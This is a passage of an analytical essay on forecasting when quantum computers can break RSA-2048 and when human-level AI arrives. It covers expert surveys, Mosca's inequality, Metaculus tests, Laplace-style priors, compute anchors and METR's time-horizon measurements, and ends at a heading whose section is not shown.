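If there are 1,000 usable qubits today and the number doubles every year, reaching 20 million would take 14.3 years and reaching one million would take 10.0. The twentyfold fall in the number required therefore brings the date forward by log₂(20), or about 4.3 years, with no change in hardware progress. Starting from only ten usable qubits gives later dates but the same 4.3-year difference. If the number doubles every 18 months instead, the difference is 6.5 years. The builders of Chicago Pile-1 did not need this correction because their threshold, k = 1, was fixed.

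The choice of estimate also changes how close company plans appear to be to breaking encryption. IBM aims to build a machine with 100,000 qubits by 2033. That is 0.5% of what an attacker needs according to the 2019 estimate, and about 10% according to Gidney's. According to the Pinnacle estimate, it would be enough if IBM could connect the qubits in the required way.

How far the qubit requirement has fallen depends on the time limit in the target. Forecasters often ask for a machine that factors the key within 24 hours, which rules out a five-day run. If doubling the qubits halved the time, a one-day attack would have needed 6.7 million qubits in 2019 and 5 million in 2025, a drop that moves the date by only five months. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because many of the qubits only store data, and an attacker can often gain a lot of speed by adding a few more. In the cat-qubit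 design, 7% more qubits cut the time from eight days to three. The Pinnacle estimate also includes an eight-hour run on a million qubits, so by 2026 the requirement at the original speed had fallen twentyfold, though with better-connected qubits.

A forecaster could also try to extrapolate the requirement, which halved about every 17 months between 2019 and 2025. But this rate comes from a few mathematical discoveries, and nothing guarantees another. In Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days*, Michael Murphy of the encryption company Arqit says that quantum computing has no equivalent of Moore's law and that advances will come in large, unpredictable steps. Researchers may still find a better method, and the existing ones will remain available if they don't. So unless the present estimates contain mistakes, a forecast that treats the requirement as fixed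 will tend to be too late.

### The survey of 26 experts

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation for the financial industry, has published an annual survey since 2019 in which experts estimate how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. They give estimates for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, and the wording of the question has stayed the same. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the latest edition, dated March 2026, includes answers from 26 experts. The average probability was 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

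Each expert picks one of seven likelihood bins, such as "very unlikely", which covers 1 to 5%, or "neither likely nor unlikely", which covers 30 to 70%. Mosca and Piani average the bottoms of the chosen bins to get the lower figure of each range and the tops to get the upper one, so the ranges are not confidence intervals. The experts' answers for the ten-year forecast were spread far more widely than the range. Six experts put the likelihood above 70%, while seven put it below 5%.

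| Survey | Experts | Average within ten years, lower figure | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | | 27% |
| 2023 | 37 | | 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19% | 34% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28% | 49% |

(The figure for 2022 is from Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*, and the one for 2023 from Mosca and Piani's summary of the 2024 survey.)

Ivezic doubts that anyone can distinguish the 2025 jump from noise with so few experts and such wide bins. One expert who moves from "very unlikely" to the middle bin raises the upper figure by 2.5 points, so six such moves would explain the whole 15-point rise. The panel also changed, and it had no members based in China, which many of the experts regard as a serious competitor.

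Some of the rise should have happened anyway, because "within ten years" ends a year later in each survey. In 2024 the lower figure was 19% for ten years and 39% for fifteen, a gain of about 4 points for each extra year, so the passing of a year accounts for about 4 of the 9 points by which the lower figure rose. The other 5 points are equivalent to the machine arriving a little over a year sooner. That is well short of the 4.3 years in the doubling calculation, although the experts knew of Gidney's result and cited it. They may already have expected such improvements. Mosca and Piani note that the 2019 to 2021 surveys gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than the latest one does, so experts who thought the machine needed 20 million qubits were at least as optimistic about its date.

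The survey closed before the 2026 estimates appeared. Ivezic prefers to track engineering measures, which anyone can update when a paper comes out. He sells advice on quantum security, and Mosca and Piani work for a company that sells protection against quantum attacks, so both sides have a financial interest. Engineering measures can't fully replace the survey, because someone still has to judge how fast they will improve.

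### Mosca's inequality

Organisations can protect themselves by switching to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. The US standards institute NIST issued the first standards in 2024. To decide when to switch, Mosca proposed comparing three lengths of time. An organisation may be too late if

shelf-life + migration time > threat time,

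where the shelf-life is how long its data must stay secret, the migration time is how long it needs to replace its encryption, and the threat time is how long it will be until the machine exists. The shelf-life counts because an adversary can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them later.

Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for 10 years and it needs 5 years to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption. If a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 12 years, an adversary could read three years' worth of messages while they still matter, because 10 plus 5 exceeds 12 by three. If the ministry waits five years before it begins migrating, that rises to eight years' worth.

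| Machine exists in | Years of messages exposed if it starts now | Years exposed if it starts in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 | 10 |
| 12 years | 3 | 8 |
| 15 years | 0 | 5 |
| 20 years | 0 | 0 |

If the machine arrives between 10 and 15 years from now, waiting exposes five more years of messages, whatever the exact date. The ministry therefore needs only a rough probability that the machine will exist within 15 years, and even a low probability can justify starting now. If migration costs €20 million and money earns 4% a year, postponing it for five years saves about €3.6 million. If losing five years of messages would do €100 million of damage in 15 years' time, that damage is worth about €56 million today. Waiting is then the worse choice if the probability is above 3.6 / 56, or about 6%. The survey's lower average for 15 years is 51%, about eight times that threshold, so the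 ministry should start now even if the experts' estimate is several times too high.

Not everyone needs to hurry under this inequality. A shop that must protect customer data for one year and can migrate in two only has to worry if a quantum computer that can break its encryption arrives within three years. Even the upper average in the 2024 survey put the chance of such a machine within five years at just 14%. The inequality also assumes that someone has copied every message, which will be true for some embassies but not for most shops.

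Many organisations know even less about how long they will take to replace their encryption than about when quantum computers will be able to break it. RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) expected the worldwide transition to take decades. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported on 24 federal agencies' progress in listing their vulnerable encryption, working out the funding they need and testing replacements. None had fully completed all three steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats*.

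### Deadlines and doubts

Governments have set migration dates without waiting for agreement on when the machine will arrive. The European Commission's roadmap gives operators of critical infrastructure until the end of 2030, and Canada wants its high-priority federal systems migrated by the end of 2031. NIST has recommended phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030, and regulators are pressing financial firms to replace RSA-2048 by 2035. Google responded to the falling estimates by moving its own deadline from the 2030s to 2029. All these dates fall before about 2040, when even the lower average probability in the survey reaches 50%.

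Sceptics can fairly point out that the estimated requirement has fallen but a machine that meets it remains far away. One expert in the 2024 survey called the gap enormous and put the odds of breaking RSA within ten years near zero, but thought progress might suddenly accelerate. Another refused to go above 50% for any date, reasoning that in 20 to 25 years researchers will either have succeeded or have found out what prevents it. A third found it very hard to give an estimate because so few engineering projects have overcome comparable difficulties. The survey also covers only people who work in the field, who may be more hopeful about it than outsiders.

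Before the recent error-correction experiments, a sceptic could suspect that adding physical qubits would never make a logical qubit better than the physical qubits it is made from. That doubt is now much harder to hold, but noise that strikes many qubits at once, or the difficulty of wiring and cooling so many, could still stop a larger machine. These problems are good reasons to distrust a forecast of any particular year but weaker reasons to postpone migration, since the ministry in the example should wait only if one puts the chance of a machine within 15 years below about 6%.

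*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, accepts that the gap is large and concludes that a timely migration to post-quantum cryptography would be finished before a machine could break their encryption, even on the optimistic assumption that one is built by 2035. Migration might also delay the machine. Klaus Mølmer, a physicist in Copenhagen, said in the 2024 survey that once post-quantum cryptography is used everywhere, sponsors will have much less reason to pay for a computer that factors large numbers.

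## Human-level AI in expert surveys and on forecasting platforms

Human-level AI is less precisely defined than factoring a 2,048-bit number. Experts who forecast quantum computers agreed on what that milestone meant, though they disagreed about the date. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, the forecast date for human-level AI differs by more than fifty years depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations.

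### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe two targets:

- High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
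- Full automation of labour exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both targets, respondents were to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the first target by 2047 and the second by 2116.

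The 69-year gap is strange, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it. Respondents may not think of jobs as bundles of tasks. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. This order seems the most promising explanation, since people who have just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs, but nobody has tested it by changing the order.

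Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the gap, but it is a mistake, since the survey's definition excluded adoption. (Their report is a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked.)

Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. Half of the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

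Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers. The table gives the median for each question.

| Target | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

Grace and colleagues got one date from these answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. So 2047 is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, which may not be a date that a typical respondent would give. Adamczewski found that the probabilities of automating every occupation by 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, near zero and near certainty, so the average describes hardly anyone. Under the original method, the average doesn't reach 80%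 until 2843, because the low cluster holds it down.

Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions and use the median probability for each year, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here. Combining the questions doesn't resolve the contradiction between them, and if respondents misunderstood one of them, the 2073 date partly reflects their mistakes. His advice to publish the spread of opinion along with the date is easier to accept.

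### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey's forecast now gives AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
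|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(The first three rows use the dates in Grace and colleagues' paper. Portfolio gives 2059 for tasks in 2022.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. A fixed difference in how people interpret the two questions wouldn't move the dates in opposite directions, so at least one of them must reflect something besides researchers' views of AI progress. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, which suggests that researchers now expect faster progress. The dates themselves are weaker evidence of when AI will reach these milestones.

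AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers that December and published them more than 18 months later, so respondents had seen none of the models of 2025 and 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled from. These researchers may know more about the newest systems, but they also have more reason to believe in them.

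Neither target has a resolution procedure. Respondents forecast what would be feasible, and a machine can be feasible without anyone having built it. Even if somebody built one, nobody could test it on every task.

### A vote by a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by letting a panel decide. In April and May 2026 it asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

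- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

(A footnote in the same article describes a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar in one respect.)

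The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of agreement before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. Multiplying the experts' figures by that 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

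AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for a target that sounds harder than the Institute's. Their target covers every task, including physical work, and machines must be cheaper than people, whereas the Institute's AGI can cost five times as much. If definitions explained all the disagreement, the Institute's date would be the earlier one. The remaining difference could come from the choice of experts, the wait for a commercial product, or the further wait for most of a panel to accept that the product qualifies. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that people who use the same definition and look at the same data still disagree a lot.

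A panel vote can settle a question that no test can, but forecasters are then predicting the panel's opinion. The Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" progress scenario by 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute at first mistakenly reported as the probability of that scenario. It restored the original wording after critics objected in comments on the forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The difference can be large. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

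### Metaculus's lists of tests

The forecasting platform Metaculus defines AGI by tests. On its question about the first "weakly general" AI, a single system has to meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award, which was for text conversation.
- It scores at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas, puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to.
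- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The question about the first general AI involves harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can exchange images and audio. It must follow instructions to assemble a complex model car using suitable robotic hardware. It must average 90% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS on the first attempt.

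Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026 shows a median forecast of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for general AI (about 1,900).

| Forecast | Resolution | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | None | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | None | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Majority of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
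| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Majority of the panel | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, one system | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four harder tests, one system | October 2032 |

Early in 2025, the median forecast date for weakly general AI was more than a year earlier than it is now. Forecasters probably chose later dates because they came to doubt that anyone would soon meet all four conditions and document it. They are less likely to have concluded that weak general intelligence itself was further off, since AI systems improved greatly in between.

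The conditions date from 2020, and some have become harder to meet for reasons unrelated to ability. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent, and Jones and Bergen's experiment doesn't automatically count as one. Developers now train language models on much of the public web, which probably contains far more than ten SAT exams. A company could train a model without those exams and have it play Montezuma's Revenge, but it would gain little.

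A median forecast can also move later just because time passes. Suppose forecasters think there is a 28% chance each year that somebody will complete the set of tests. The median is then always about 2.1 years away, roughly the time from July 2026 to August 2028. If forecasters still give the same yearly chance after a year has passed, the median date will be a year later too. Some forecasters may also have become more sceptical about AI itself, but the median alone doesn't show how much of the change is due to that.

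Many other forecasts use the word AGI with no definition beside it. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* takes its figures from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. As of its last update in June 2026, it gave a 27% chance of AGI before 2028, 49% before 2030 and 68% before 2035. It also gave a 30% chance that by the end of 2026 AGI "performs any computer-based task in 1 hour". That is higher than the 27% chance of AGI before 2028, even though the deadline is a year earlier. Either the two forecasts use different definitions of AGI, or the forecasters contradict each other.

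### Counting the years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) asked what someone could forecast without knowing anything about how capable AI systems are. He treated each year of AI research as an attempt that either produces AGI or fails.

The simplest version uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). AI became a field in 1956, so by 2026 there had been 70 years without AGI, and the chance that the next year fails too is 71/72. For the year after that it is 72/73, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions for the next ten years leaves 71/81, because everything in between cancels. The chance of at least one success is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. In general, for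 the next k years, it is

k / (n + k + 1).

The calculation needs no scale of capability, but it does need a start date and a unit of trial.

| How the forecaster counts | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Years since Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, 1837 | 5% |
| Years since AI became a field, 1956 | 12% |
| Decades since 1956 | 11% |
| Years since the breakthrough in deep learning, 2012 | 40% |
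| Units of research effort since 1956, if effort doubles every ten years | about 50% |

The estimate depends little on whether attempts are counted in years or decades, but it changes a lot if they are counted by research effort. If effort doubles every ten years, researchers will do about as much work in the next ten years as in the previous seventy, roughly doubling the total number of attempts.

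Laplace's rule also starts out absurdly hopeful. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, which is more optimistic than even Simon and Newell were about chess. Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a much smaller chance, f, based on the record of other ambitious research goals. The formula becomes

k / (n + k + 1/f − 1).

Davidson's central value for a calendar year was 1/300, which gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026. With 1/100 the chance is 5.6%, and with 1/1,000 it is 0.9%. Davidson also counted attempts by research effort and by computing power, and his overall estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

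The calculation would give the same answer for 2026 if nobody had ever built a language model. Every year without AGI lowers the yearly chance a little, however much AI systems improved during that year. Davidson intended the result as a starting point, which a forecaster should adjust for other evidence. That is a sensible use, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a probability of 90% or 0.01%. But the most important other evidence is how close present systems are to AGI, and judging that requires some measure of capability.

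### Computation as a substitute

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), also for Open Philanthropy, tracks an input instead. It forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then used trends in the price of computing, the efficiency of training methods, and the amount developers are willing to spend to forecast when someone could afford that much. These quantities have a true zero and a long record, like the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied.

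The first step uses the biological anchors. A human brain may perform the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's upbringing takes roughly 10^24 operations. If training an AI system is like raising a child, this is a first estimate of the threshold. But a child is born with a brain that evolution shaped. If training has to repeat the work of evolution, the estimate is the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries, which Cotra put at about 10^41 operations.

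These anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude. If affordable computation, adjusted for better training methods, grows tenfold every two years, covering that range takes 34 years. Cotra gave most of the weight to intermediate anchors based on how neural networks learn, but these also vary widely. A system that gets feedback within seconds can learn from many more examples than one that waits months. The range of plausible waits adds about six orders of magnitude, or another 12 years at the same rate.

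The compute trends can be excellent and the date still unreliable, because nobody knows how much computation produces which abilities. Fermi also tracked a proxy, the neutron count, but he had an equation that connected it to the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) makes the most severe version of this criticism, arguing that evolution and brains use computation so differently from engineers that their consumption is no guide to what engineers will need. That goes somewhat too far, since the brain at least shows that human intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation. But it doesn't show that 10^24 operations will be enough with current methods. Developers have since passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 many times without general agreement that they have built transformative AI, though Cotra had given the childhood anchor little weight.

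In 2022 she moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she now pictured a lower bar, AI that can automate AI research, and partly because training with quick feedback seemed more likely to be enough. The first reason is a judgment about the target, and the second is about the link between computation and ability. She could not have drawn either from the compute trends. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now put AGI in the 2030s, and they call for independent teams to test the assumptions of the most influential models.

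They also regard the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models as a strong signal. It is some evidence, but these methods are less independent than they look, because the same people read all three and saw the same chatbots. Counting failures relies on different reasoning and supports later dates.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think forecasters of human-level AI are predicting the wrong thing. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of general capability will have sudden effects when a system reaches it. A nuclear test, by contrast, was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences for every government. A company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a new reason to act, because businesses would still have to find uses for it, reorganise their work and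 build safeguards, which can take decades.

Contracts are a small exception, because they can give AGI legal consequences. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, since some of Microsoft's rights depended on it. But a contract can attach consequences to any event, so this doesn't make AGI a natural threshold.

A more serious objection is that AI might accelerate its own development without waiting for ordinary businesses to adopt it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. When asked more directly, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of dramatic acceleration within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty. Most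 of these researchers therefore seem to expect gradual change, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, though 20% is a high probability for something so disruptive.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a measure of AGI, which it defines as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide this target into ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the score. On this measure, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57%.

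The score's past growth may be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. The score rose 30 points in 29 months, and at that pace the remaining 43 points would take 42 more months, which puts AGI in early 2029. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could perfect the other nine abilities, reach 90% and still forget everything between conversations. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare such a system to someone with amnesia. Gaining the last 10 points would depend on solving a research problem, and progress on the other 90 is little help in predicting when that will happen. The equal weighting of the ten abilities is also a choice. Psychologists derived the abilities from tests on people, in whom strengths tend to go together, which is often not the case in AI systems.

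The definition is still an improvement on looser wording because it lets two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI find out which ability they disagree about. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, 22% thought that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. It was a small poll, but "a wide range" is a much easier target than "every task", and some respondents could reasonably think that existing systems had met it.

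Hendrycks and his co-authors have answered the complaint that AGI is vague, but Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that reaching AGI has no particular consequence. A score of 100% on Hendrycks's measure wouldn't show that a system had become dangerous, and a system that scores lower because it has no long-term memory might already be able to help someone attack a computer network. A company that waited for AGI before strengthening its safeguards could therefore act far too late.

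Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for a range of dates and choose observable events that would make them revise their plans. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first is fairly easy to check, but the second would need an agreed way to count research, which doesn't exist yet.

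## METR's time horizon as a scale for extrapolation

A scale already exists for one of the events that Sarma and colleagues want governments to watch for: AI completing a software project of several weeks. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has charted the time horizons of new models since March 2025. The chart gives a model's ability in hours of human work, which is easy to understand. Its points have risen steadily enough that forecasters draw a line through them and read off a date. Measurement errors that change the slope of that line affect the date very differently from errors that only raise or lower it.

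### From timed engineers to a horizon

METR starts with software tasks that a computer can score automatically. The January 2026 version has 228, from looking up a fact to programming jobs that take a person up to about 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR measures the time each task takes a person. METR recruits software engineers, who typically make about four attempts at a task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two attempts succeed, one in 30 minutes and the other in two hours, the geometric mean is one hour (the square root of 0.5 × 2), while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. METR used an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement, often because too few engineers succeeded.

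The AI models then attempt the same tasks, typically eight times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail (METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives these details). For each model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

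Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The curve has only two parameters, so these two points determine it and give a β of about 0.41.

| Human time for the task | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
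| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 167 hours | 11% |

The last row shows how easily one can carry the formula past the evidence, since METR had no task anywhere near 167 hours long.

In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa, who helped devise the method, corrects some common misreadings of it. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for five hours, because AI systems usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean a company can hand over every task shorter than five hours. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has the data for 95% or 99%. Kwa agrees that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. But he estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task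 lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. Kwa notes that if a model gets better at very long tasks, its fitted curve flattens, which can lower its 80% horizon. The Decoder took Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes to mean that the model did well mainly on longer tasks, but some of that contrast between longer and shorter tasks may come from how the curve is fitted.

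METR uses release dates only to plot the results. The formula doesn't contain them, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

### The trend and its revisions

The first chart, in March 2025, showed that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR extrapolated this trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original 170 tasks with the current 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured how long people take for only five of those 31.

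| Models released | Doubling time in days, original tasks | Doubling time in days, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row shows little of the new tasks' effect, because METR did not run the oldest models on them and reused their earlier horizon estimates. In the other rows, the new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and both changes make the trend line steeper. But the choice of period matters more than the choice of tasks. A forecaster who fits all the models since 2019 gets a doubling time more than twice as long as one who starts in 2024.

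METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR needs tasks a model can't do to find where it starts to fail, and the best models were succeeding at most of the tasks. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In March METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to 4o4-ai's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of METR's note.

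METR had few long tasks mainly because they were so expensive to make. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), Kwa said the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars and had still spent over $150,000. Another METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it no longer seemed very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and doubted that colleagues could by then create tasks long enough to measure the true horizon.

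*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is an update that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information's account of the results, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

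METR also tested work that needs judgement, and the models did much worse. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding success, which is hard to do when a computer can't check the answer. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AGI is not a milestone, welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

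### From 16 hours to a working month

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of about 16 hours. That horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours (log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4). If a working week is 40 hours, the models in the November update are about 2.1 doublings short of a month.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months, doubling every 3.6 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
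|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 3.4 | 12.2 | 23.7 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 14.4 |

The two starting points give May and July 2027 at the faster rate, and the first months of 2028 at the slower rate. The original forecast of 2030 therefore looks too late even if the horizon goes back to doubling every seven months, because the horizon has grown faster than that since METR made the forecast.

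All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth must eventually speed up, because a system that matched people at everything would have an infinite horizon. But there is little data on how quickly this would happen. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Kwa reports that changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

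The definition of success also affects the growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* criticizes the 50% standard and instead measures the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than METR's human testers did. By that measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period. The horizon is now the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one. People also fail more often on long tasks, so if the two curves slope similarly, a slight improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. Once the model's curve lies wholly above the human one, they never cross and the horizon is infinite. Kwa says that METR's testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. If so, the human curve is too low, which makes the models look closer to people than they are.

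It is also unclear what a one-month horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration. Kwa asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job without feedback. He says there is no right answer because none of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a person. The choice of one month, or 167 hours, was also not based on when AI becomes dangerous.

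### A model that cheated

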